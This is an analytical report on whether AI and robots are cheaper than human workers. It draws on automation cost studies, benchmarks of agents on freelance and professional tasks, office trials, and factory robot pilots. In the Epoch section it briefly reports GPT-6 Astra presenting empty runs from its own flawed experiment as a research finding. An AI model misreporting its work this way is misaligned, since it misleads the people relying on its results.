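Svanberg and colleagues found at least one vision task in 36% of American jobs outside farming, but only 8% of jobs had one worth automating. Of the pay that went to vision tasks, 23% was for work that a machine could do more cheaply. No single change in costs raised this share above 33%, and free data, free computing and a small engineering team together raised it to only 49%. Sharing systems raised it much further, to 88% if one system did each task for the whole country.

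The estimates are least certain for tasks where mistakes matter most. About 40% of the tasks need more than 95% accuracy, and the cost model had no data above that level. The survey respondents may also have had only a vague idea of how many errors are acceptable.

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, added an option that the earlier study had left out. A company can buy a less accurate system and keep people for whatever it can't settle. To work out how much labour this saves, they measured how much uncertainty each task involves. An inspector who decides whether a part works has two possible answers, while a zoologist identifying an animal may have 260. The formula is:

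> share of labour saved = uncertainty the AI removes ÷ uncertainty a competent worker removes

They then trained an image model under 80 different settings to see what each improvement costs, and the returns fell quickly. On a task with two possible answers, a small system saved 80% of the labour. Using four times the data, five times the training and a model twenty times the size raised that to only 91%.

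For companies building their own systems, automation was worthwhile for 10.8% of the pay in question, with partial automation accounting for 8.4 percentage points and full automation for 2.4. The 10.8% figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 23%, because it counts only the labour saved on the visual part of each task. If one system served the whole economy, the total rose to 99.6%, and full automation alone made up 95.8%.

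Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often permanent rather than a stage on the way to full automation. Their numbers support this only when each company pays for its own system. If companies share the cost, replacing the worker is nearly always cheaper. Their formula may also overstate the benefits of partial automation, since it assumes that removing 80% of the uncertainty saves 80% of the time. They cite an experiment in which radiologists who saw an AI's predictions did not always make better diagnoses. The model also holds wages fixed and leaves out any new work that AI creates.

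A general-purpose language model is closer to the shared system, because one company trains it and many others use it. But each customer still has some separate costs, such as the checking programs in the engineering study. Svanberg and colleagues also expected sharing to spread slowly, because companies guard their data and a seller has to persuade each of them to buy.

### What an expensive machine is for

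The break-even rule assumes that a machine will do work people already do. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, doubted that anyone would use a very expensive thinking machine for such work. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions a second). He based this on robot vision programs, which needed about 1,000 MIPS to do the same processing as the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.

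The biggest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and ran at a few million MIPS. Moravec expected machines powerful enough to match a brain within about ten years, but he thought their owners would use them for physical and mathematical problems that nothing else could solve, rather than as artificial workers, because millions of people could be hired for less. Human-like machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, for example when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

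This is the main challenge to the idea that cheap labour comes first. If Moravec was right, there would be a period when AI could do a person's job but nobody would use it for that, and it would pay for itself in science instead. It would then only have to cost less than the value of solving a scientific problem, which can be far higher than anyone's wage.

He gave a rough idea of how long this might last in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), in an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson. He imagined ten researchers who each had a supercomputer costing $10 million a year, with the price of computing halving annually. They might have AI with full human performance by year 14, but few uses would be worth $10 million a year. The cost would take another seven years to fall below the $100,000 a year he assumed for a human researcher.

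Another commentator, David Villa, thought the expensive machine might be worth building anyway. If $20 million bought something close to human intelligence, then $30 million or $40 million might buy something beyond it, which could lead to much cheaper and better machines. Moravec replied that the cost would be at least hundreds of millions, that too few people believed it would pay off, and that cheaper computers would reach the same level only a few years later. He was probably right about investors in 1998, but investors have since spent billions of dollars on training AI, as Villa hoped.

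Moravec's argument is weaker for software than for robots. He compared the price of one machine with the price of one worker, but a trained model can run as many copies. He himself noted that every customer's copy of a program arrives fully trained. A system that costs billions to develop can therefore cost cents to use, and its owner can sell it for routine work and hard problems at the same time. The argument still applies to robots, because each one needs its own body, and to problems so hard that a model has to run for a long time to find one answer.

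His $1,000 limit was stricter than necessary, even for robots. The warehouse in the earlier example could spend up to $5.20 an hour on its robot's computing, or $78,000 over the robot's life, before a person became cheaper.

### Three candidates for the first use

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the case for cheap labour in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They first noted that the United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research and development (R&D) labour. They attributed only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988 to R&D, and much of the benefit of R&D went to people who hadn't paid for it.

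They also argued that research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do need abstract reasoning alone. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI that could do all 14 could probably do most other jobs, so they expected AI to take over a large share of ordinary work before science sped up much.

This is a good argument about where most of the money will eventually come from, but a weaker one about what comes first. A company can sell AI that helps with six of a scientist's tasks long before it can sell AI that replaces a scientist or an office worker. The tasks people still have to do also limit the gains from cheap labour, as with Binder's leftover factory tasks. The economists Jones and Tonetti built such a limit into a model of economic growth. In their model, automation made growth accelerate,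 but the acceleration had added only 4% to output by 2040.

AI will be profitable on problems that need scarce expertise before it is profitable as cheap labour if it can do something that few or no people can, and someone will pay more for the result than the computing costs. Svanberg and colleagues thought this order unlikely because accuracy gets steeply more expensive as it rises, so a system that equals a worker should become worthwhile before one that beats the worker. That makes sense for a camera that inspects parts, where a better system is a more accurate one. Language models are more uneven. Infante describes them as having high ceilings and low floors, because they can solve problems most people can't but also make mistakes that a small child might make. Such a model could be worth paying for on a hard problem with an easily checked answer well before anyone would trust it to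 do a clerk's job.

AI research could be automated first because the developer is its own customer, so it doesn't need to find a buyer or learn another firm's business. A better training method can also make all its other products cheaper. Erdil and Barnett objected that new ideas need experiments, and experiments need chips. If researchers and chips were as hard to substitute for each other as workers and machines are in American factories, progress from software alone would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. They acknowledged that nobody has a good estimate of how easily one can replace the other in AI research.

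METR has compared agents with people on a small piece of AI research, a contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about $2,500 of human work, mostly on ideas that failed, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. It then calculated how much someone could spend on each of six AI models before people became better value. The limits ranged from $0 to $3,300, which would buy an improvement of about 1.3% from people. A July note from METR (2026) suggests why the limits were so low: on most tasks, agents' results level off sooner than people's as spending rises. Agents could therefore be better value than people for small pieces of research but not for long projects.

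By 2026 people were using AI to do routine jobs such as transcription, to prove open mathematical problems, and to write the AI companies' own code. This doesn't fit the order Erdil and Barnett predicted, because the proofs came before AI had taken over a large share of ordinary jobs.

Job figures offer little support for cheap labour coming first, though they don't rule it out. Esposito and Zhang found no link between American job creation and losses up to the first quarter of 2026 and how exposed the work was to language models. In their economic model, a sudden improvement in AI cuts paid hours by 4.6%, but the same improvement spread over seven years cuts them by only a quarter of a percent, which would be hard to distinguish from no effect. Companies can also use AI for part of everyone's work without cutting jobs.

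Esposito and Zhang also cite studies in which the number of new businesses rose by 10% to 20% in industries where AI can help people start one. Comparing AI's cost with wages can miss this use, because some of these founders would otherwise have hired nobody.

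## Tests of AI on paid work that needs no body

To work out whether AI is cheaper than a worker, a buyer has to know how much of the AI's output will be good enough and how long it will take to check. Price lists don't include either figure, but several groups have tried to measure how much of the output is good enough by giving AI agents jobs that people do for pay on a computer.

### The Remote Labor Index

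The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI, is the test closest to a real sale. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes its 240 finished projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. Each consists of the client's brief, the accompanying files and the professional's finished work. The projects include animated adverts, floor plans, sound effects, jewellery designs and data analysis. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and half cost more than $200. A few big jobs raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633, or about $22 an hour. That is a low price to beat, slightly under the $25 ceiling that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set for the whole economy.

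An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional. Three judges then compare the two results and decide by majority whether the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it as the work they had ordered. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish. The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but agreement was easy because nearly all the AI work they saw in 2025 was plainly bad. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the work improves.

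In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had 2.5% of its projects accepted. Those six projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, so they were cheaper than average. The failures were often crude. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and about 18% of all submissions contained corrupted files.

By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the newer model, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best rate had risen about sixteenfold in 13 months and nearly doubled with a single release.

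Better models account for only part of this improvement. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original spending limit as $30 a project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the limit had risen by July to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The agents also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it passed or the money ran out. A buyer can arrange all of this too, so the improvement is real, but some of it costs extra.

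The July tests also showed that the results are hard to check. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. For one job, a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator. The picture was supposed to show GPT-5.5's 3D design, but the actual 3D file contained a malformed block, which anyone who looked only at the picture would have missed.

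### What an accepted project costs

Accepted work was good enough, but the buyer may not have saved money, because somebody also has to pay for the rejected attempts.

The index's own measure of savings uses the cheapest acceptable version of each project, whether from a person or an AI. If the AI fails, the saving on that project is zero. Suppose a client has two $200 projects, and an AI attempts both for $50 each and succeeds at one. The measure assumes the client pays $250 instead of $400, a saving of 37.5%. A real client would also pay for the failed attempt, so the saving would be 25%. The measure is accurate only for someone who knows in advance which projects the AI can do.

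Checking the AI's work takes additional time. The judges took 11.4 minutes on average to reach a verdict, and they had a professional's finished version to compare the work with. A client who hires an AI instead of a professional has no such version. Checking is not easy even when success is measured by a number. The Decoder reported that in METR's contest to train a language model faster, the apparent improvements by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise.

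A hypothetical example shows how the costs combine. An agency has 100 projects and gives them all to an AI first. Freelancers would charge $200 per project.

- Each attempt costs $50, or $5,000 in all.
- Checking takes 15 minutes of someone's time at $60 an hour, or $1,500 in all.
- The AI gets 40 projects right, close to Fable 5.2's rate, and 60 wrong.
- The checker catches 54 of the 60 failures and sends them to freelancers. The other six slip through, and each costs $500 to put right, or $3,000 in all.

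The agency has accepted 46 results, six of them bad, and has spent $9,500 on them. That is $207 per accepted result, slightly more than a freelancer would have charged. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Change | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|
| None | $207 |
| An attempt costs $10 | $120 |
| The AI gets 80 projects right | $91 |
| The AI gets only 16 right, about Fable 5's rate | $439 |
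| Checking takes an hour | $304 |
| An undetected error costs $2,000 | $402 |

The example favors the freelancers, because their work also needs checking and is sometimes wrong. Giving the AI every project without first judging which ones suit it is also unrealistic. If the agency learned to pick the 50 most suitable projects, and those included 35 of the 40 that the AI can do, the cost would fall to about $110. Using AI on some projects could therefore make economic sense for a buyer even though the AI fails at most projects overall.

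The price of an attempt is probably the easiest of these numbers to reduce, because AI companies compete on price, while no similar competition reduces checking time. Anthropic charges $40 per million tokens (units of text) written by Fable 5.2, down from $50 for the previous version. Competition has cut costs faster than that. On a test of professional assignments called Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points above Fable 5.2 at about 5% of Fable's estimated cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

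### Blind comparisons with professionals

AI looked much more capable on OpenAI's GDPval test, released in September 2025. Professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Others in the same occupation compared an AI's version with a person's, without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the person in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in about 71%.

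In October 2025, between those two results, the best agent got only 2.5% of the freelance projects accepted. The gap is partly due to the kind of work. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which suits language models, whereas the freelance projects involve a lot of video, sound and 3D design. GDPval prompts also contain everything the model needs to know, as Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* points out. At work, finding that information is often much of the job. The gap also depends on what the judges were asked. GDPval's experts chose the version they preferred, which doesn't show that they would pay for it, and they agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

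OpenAI also estimated that the models did these tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than the professionals, counting only the model's running time and price. At that rate, a job that costs $200 when a professional does it would cost $2. Fifteen minutes of checking at $60 an hour would raise that to $17, making the AI only about 12 times cheaper, even if it never made a mistake.

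OpenAI has since written a harder version for its own use, GDPval v2, with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra while writing 22% less. Both quality and cost clearly improved in a short time.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, object to GDPval's choice of occupations. GDPval's designers picked fields by their share of the economy, but much ordinary work isn't valuable enough to justify the price of the best models. For GDPx, Kan and colleagues instead chose eleven fields where they expect strong AI to be worth most, including chip design, trading and law. The best model passed 12% of the tasks when the test came out in November 2026, and almost every model scored zero in finance and law. One finance task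 requires the model to find the facts about a company takeover in roughly 2,000 files.

AI can be worth using on such work even if its score is low. Passing 12% of jobs that would each cost $20,000 could be worth more than passing 41% of jobs that cost $200. But the buyer has to find the good 12%, and an expert's time is expensive. This problem is worse in AA-Briefcase, which tests AI on projects that last several weeks and leave behind thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. Fable 5 met every requirement on 3% of the tasks, at more than $31 an attempt, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Each complete success therefore cost over $1,000 in computing, and someone would have to check about 33 pieces of work to find it. Stronger models' mistakes were also harder to spot, because they met the main requirements but missed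 details that could be found only by combining several sources.

### How long a task AI can finish

To measure the ability of AI models, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person eight hours, but it can't necessarily be left alone for a day.

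Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-4 had a horizon of four minutes in 2023 and GPT-5 had one of about three hours in August 2025. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR had few left with which to find its limit. In May, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours, the upper end of what it could measure. Later, stronger models have presumably passed that point.

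Few customers would accept a model that fails half the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. METR fits a logistic curve, on which each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by the same proportion, about a third between these two points. If the curve also holds at higher success rates, a buyer who needed 95% could use the model only for tasks of up to about two minutes.

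The same curve implies a lower cost for longer tasks. In the rough model from *Agent economics*, each success at an eight-hour task costs about $4,100 for an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks. If the odds of success fall by only a third each time the task length doubles, the agent completes about 23% of the eight-hour tasks, and each success costs about $70. METR's measurements therefore don't support the steep rise in cost that the model predicts.

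Outside software, how long a task takes people may not predict whether AI can do it. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful at projects that had taken people longer. AI still fails at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but an agent can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A 16-hour horizon on programming tasks therefore does not show what AI can do for an architect.

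METR's chart may be a poor guide even to programming and research inside a company. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares it with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the chart would suggest. Naam blames the choice of test tasks, which have to be tidy enough for a program to mark. The company data is stronger evidence about usefulness than a test is, though it comes from two companies whose work is unusually difficult.

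### AI at work in one office

In February Anson Ho, a researcher at the research group Epoch AI, gave AI several of his own tasks, and it failed all of them. In October the group tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results by the standard it expects of its staff.

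Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work. The requirements they missed also tended to be the difficult ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these blanks as a finding about the models. Fixing a mistake like that takes someone who understands the experiment well enough to have run it.

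In November Epoch tried again with six newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its general index of AI ability. None met the standard for an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

Epoch tested AI on only eleven tasks at one small organisation, and the way it chose them makes AI look worse than it is. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers remove each task once AI masters it, the test will keep showing failure however much of the office's work AI has taken over. The chart task is also the only case here of an employer changing how it works after seeing the results.

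### Workers with and without AI

Most companies give AI to their staff rather than handing it whole projects. The way to measure the benefit is to choose at random who may use it, or for which tasks.

In 2025, METR tested whether AI sped up 16 experienced programmers on 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them about 20%. They lost time writing instructions, waiting for answers, and checking and correcting code that was nearly right.

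The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The programmers' mistaken impression, which was off by almost 40 percentage points, matters more now because companies often judge AI by asking employees how much time it saves them.

In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up study with newer tools. Programmers from the first study now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because the study missed the work where AI helps most. Many programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, or held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. Their refusal is some evidence that AI is worth paying for, although the first study showed that programmers can badly misjudge how much it helps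 them.

### What the tests leave out

The 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index applies to only part of remote work, since the index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out tutoring and other work that involves talking to the client, jobs done in a team, and jobs whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also asked the freelancers to supply missing files and clarify unclear instructions, so the agents started with better briefs than many freelancers get.

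At work, one task usually depends on others, and the goal can change halfway through. As Lee notes, it isn't always clear what needs doing, and people can disagree about whether the result is any good. An agent that carries out written briefs very well may be of limited use to a client who doesn't yet know what to ask for. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls the model "almost" an AGI, but by a definition limited to intellectual tasks on a computer, which are only part of the work in most jobs.

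Nobody in these tests has to answer for a mistake, either. A client can refuse to pay a freelancer, ask for the work again or sue. An AI company normally charges for the text its model reads and writes, whether or not the result is usable, so the buyer bears the loss. Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark for legal work, is closer to real conditions because any serious factual error, such as an invented citation, gets a zero, though a law firm can lose a client over an invented citation in court and loses nothing when a model fails the test. GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2 at about a sixth of the cost, IBTimes UK reported.

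One Useful Thing also describes a test much closer to a whole job. Fable 5.2 had to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of the user's time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment salespeople which parks and water projects are about to get money. It then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments and produced the first issues, a marketing plan and a price list, but the newsletter still has to find subscribers.

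## Trials of robots: hands, reliability and cost

Unloading a lorry takes hands, unlike writing a newsletter. A robot that fails at it may have a poor body, poor software or both. The cause affects how long a fix will take, because a company can send better software to all its robots overnight but has to design, test and manufacture a better hand.

### Why Brooks expects hands to take so long

In September 2025, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Brooks has sold thousands of two-armed robots to factories. He also has a stake in the question, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money.

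His argument starts with touch. A human hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, roughly 1,000 of them in each fingertip. A laboratory in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches and took four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel the rest of her hand.

Software has learned to handle speech, images and text from huge numbers of examples, and robot companies hope robots can learn to use their hands the same way. In 2025 Tesla and Figure, another humanoid maker, were turning to video of people doing chores. Brooks objects that video records where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Speech software could learn from recordings because telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs and how to store them. Nobody has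 done this for touch, so even a huge amount of video may lack the necessary information.

Brooks also doubts the hardware. Most factory robots still grip with two flat fingers or a suction cup, because nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work.

Brooks's last worry is that a falling robot could hurt someone. Today's humanoids balance by driving stiff legs with powerful motors, and if one falls, its legs can swing hard into anyone nearby. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much and needs at least eight times the energy, so a harmless half-size robot doesn't show that a full-size one is safe. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away, which would rule the robots out of nursing and many other jobs.

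### Replies to Brooks

Brooks had mentioned fifteen tasks, all easy for an eight-year-old, that his colleague Benjie Holson proposed as a robot Olympics. Robots beat the test within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. A robot trained by the company Physical Intelligence inserted a key and spread peanut butter using cameras alone, though Holson had assumed both tasks would require a sense of force. The company trained it on hundreds of recordings of each task being done by remote control. Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do.

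This is strong evidence that some fiddly jobs don't need touch. It is weaker evidence against Brooks's date, because he accepts that a robot can learn a single task but doubts that the skill carries over to other tasks. A reader of his essay offered a different counterexample, a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is nothing like that of factory workers, who often have to reach into places they can't see and pick out the right object.

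The lack of touch data that Brooks described may not last. The AI laboratory Google DeepMind trained its newest robot model partly on 5,000 hours of recorded touch, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). That is far less data than the text that language models learn from, but it shows that companies have started to collect it.

In a reply about safety, the humanoid maker Agility Robotics noted that factories can keep a robot in its own area, as they already do with other robots. It conservatively estimated that a robot able to leave that area safely was 24 months away. Brooks told his readers not to expect one soon. Separation works well in a warehouse but not in a care home, where a robot would have to work close to people.

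DeepMind's own results show that robots still struggle to use fingers. Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that with the model of that name, released in July 2026, a five-fingered hand succeeded at screwing into a lamp holder in 36% of attempts and at unscrewing in 92%. A two-fingered gripper on another robot had an 89.6% success rate at precise insertion. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that the five-fingered hand succeeded at closing a ziplock bag in only 40% of attempts. It attributes the difference between screwing and unscrewing to control, since the hand was the same. That is plausible, but a hand that could feel the thread might need less sophisticated control, so the result doesn't fully separate the limits of the hand from those of the software.

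The next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, is better evidence. It came out in November and ran on the same Apollo 2 humanoid with the same model of hand. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) reports that success rates rose by 30% to 100%, depending on the task, and that the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. Most of that improvement must have come from software and training, so the bodies had been capable of more than the earlier software allowed.

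### People at the controls

Another way to test a robot's body is to have a person control it instead of software. In his exchange with Paul Christiano, Sanders pointed out that remotely operated robots are rare, although plenty of people around the world would operate one for $1 an hour. If a person can't operate these robots profitably, a program as clever as a person presumably couldn't either.

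The warehouse robot from the break-even example shows how strong this argument could be. Its purchase, energy and repairs come to $7 an hour. With an operator costing $1 an hour, the total is $8, so the robot is cheaper than a $26-an-hour worker if it does at least 31% as much work. With a $5 operator, it needs to do only 46% as much. If remotely controlled robots could work half as fast as people and cost this little to own, we would expect warehouses to use them widely.

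But remote control tests the connection between operator and robot as well as the robot's body. In a passage that Brooks quotes, Holson says operators get little or no sense of force, can't feel what the robot touches, and can hardly do more with its fingers than open and close them. Distance also adds a delay. Software running on the robot would avoid that delay and could use every sensor directly. Even with a perfect connection, robot bodies may have been too expensive, or have broken too often, to be profitable.

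Physical Intelligence's recordings support a narrower version of Sanders's point. Operators used the robots to do the key and peanut butter tasks hundreds of times, so the robots' bodies can do them. The lack of paid work for remotely operated robots probably has more to do with speed, breakdowns and price than with what robots can physically do. Sanders's argument was also stronger in 2023, when humanoids were scarcer.

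### Language models at the controls

In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis put nine general-purpose AI models in charge of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The models wrote code to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model practiced ten household and industrial tasks five times each, then attempted them with new room layouts and lighting. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts.

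All nine models steered around packages in a warehouse without touching them. None got any items into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put five dishes in the rack. When a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot squeezed it between its palms without using its fingers. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine broke a dish despite having information that it was fragile.

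The simulation can't show whether the models or the hands caused the failures. Artificial Analysis could find out by letting people operate the same simulated robot. If those people also failed to load the washing machine, the hands would be the more likely cause.

Tests on real robots suggest that the obstacle is software, though not a lack of intelligence. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to move a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained to do it. GPT-6 Astra can move a robot arm directly, and OpenAI employee Thijs Simonian used it to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. However, it pauses for seconds at a time to work out the next movement, which is too slow for most jobs, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

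Astra also briefly ranked first in RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that Astra excelled at tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number. Specialised robot models were more precise, and a few more precision tasks would have changed the winner.

Part of the slowness is easy to fix. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with robot arms. It succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes and an average computing cost of $164. Robocurve then kept the same model and arms but added tools for changing the arms' speed and sending several commands at once. Astra succeeded in all ten attempts, taking about four minutes and costing under $13 each. Computing still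 cost about $190 an hour, for a task a person does in seconds.

Wang Xingxing, who founded the Chinese robot maker Unitree, calls the remaining problem the "last millimetre". He argues that AI can now plan the work, but its commands don't quite match what the robot's body does. He expects a solution within one or two years, according to Dir.bg's *Хуманоидни роботи на Unitree вече рисуват и играят шах без предварително обучение*. Wang sells humanoids, so his estimate deserves some suspicion. A co-founder of the chip maker Moore Threads was more cautious and blamed expensive hardware and a shortage of data.

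### Why 96% can be too low

The Mercedes-Benz trial tested DeepMind's software on working production lines in Germany and Hungary. The Apollo 2, a robot from the American company Apptronik, took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car needed. It succeeded 96% of the time and corrected some gaps without help, according to Infobae. Mercedes had been exploring uses for an earlier Apollo since March 2024, according to Axios' *Humanoid robots are joining Mercedes' assembly line* (2024). More than two and a half years later, DeepMind still called the work a pilot.

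People make almost no mistakes on repetitive work like this, as RBC-Ukraine's *Роботи опановують людську моторику* notes. The effect of a few failures depends on how many steps have to go right. Fang, Tao and Li (2026), in *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology*, use a simple formula for this:

> chance that the whole line works = (chance that one station works)^(number of stations)

With 50 stations that each succeed 99% of the time, 60.5% of cycles run without a fault. The table applies the same formula to other success rates. It also gives the expected number of failures at one station in an eight-hour shift if each repetition takes 76 seconds, the pace of a humanoid robot in a car factory run by the Chinese company Xiaomi.

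| Success rate at each station | Failures per shift at one station | Cycles without a fault on a 50-station line |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 15 | 13% |
| 98% | 8 | 36% |
| 99% | 4 | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 95% |
| 99.99% | 0.04 | 99.5% |

A failure that the robot notices and corrects may delay work by a few seconds, but one that stops the line can cost far more than the robot saves. Suppose a line has 200 workers who each cost $40 an hour. A two-minute stop wastes about $267, so fifteen stops in a shift waste $4,000, while replacing one worker with the robot saves $320. If someone catches the wrong tray before it reaches the line, 96% could be good enough.

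The last few percentage points may also take the longest. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, DeepMind's Kanishka Rao said closing the 4% gap would be difficult, and his colleague Carolina Parada said developers have to choose between accuracy at one task and the ability to do many. That choice weakens the case for a humanoid, whose main advantage over a simpler machine is supposed to be that it can do many jobs.

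Xiaomi's progress shows that the gap between robots and people can narrow quickly at one workstation. Its humanoid succeeded 90.2% of the time in a three-hour run without human control, failing about 14 times in 142 repetitions. Christa reports in *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* that the rate reached 98% within a few months, which Xiaomi says is one percentage point below the human level. If so, the robot fails about twice as often as a person, which some factories might accept.

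### Longer deployments

Three hours is a short test for a machine that has to last for years. At BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, Figure's humanoid placed sheet metal parts in fixtures during a first trial of several weeks, according to BMW Group. The news site Tilacum reports that the robot worked a total of 1,250 hours, with a 99% success rate on a task that allowed errors of up to 5 millimetres. Tilacum attributes the work to a newer robot than the one BMW named, so its figures should be treated with caution. Even if correct, 1,250 hours is about seven months of full-time work for a person, and a twelfth of the 15,000 hours assumed in the warehouse example.

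BMW has since brought a different humanoid, AEON, to its factory in Leipzig, where it carries materials to the production line. According to BMW Group, AEON has wheels instead of feet. Brooks predicted that many successful "humanoids" would have wheels, grippers and perhaps one or three arms, and that people would still call them humanoids.

In China, robots from AGIBOT load machines and assemble parts for electronics and car suppliers, and humanoids from Galbot have moved from a trial to daily work in pharmacies. But the research firm Counterpoint classed factory and warehouse use in late 2026 as proof of concept, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Epoch AI points out that most industrial robots still follow scripts or a remote operator.

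Long deployments reveal faults that short tests miss. Understanding Robots reports that some of Agility's older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually flexed out of position. A robot made by Fauna Robotics could walk on almost any surface but tripped on a thick carpet. Better software might have helped the robot on the carpet, but it wouldn't have kept the chip in place. A buyer also can't tell from a success rate how many parts the robot handles in an hour or how often someone has to step in.

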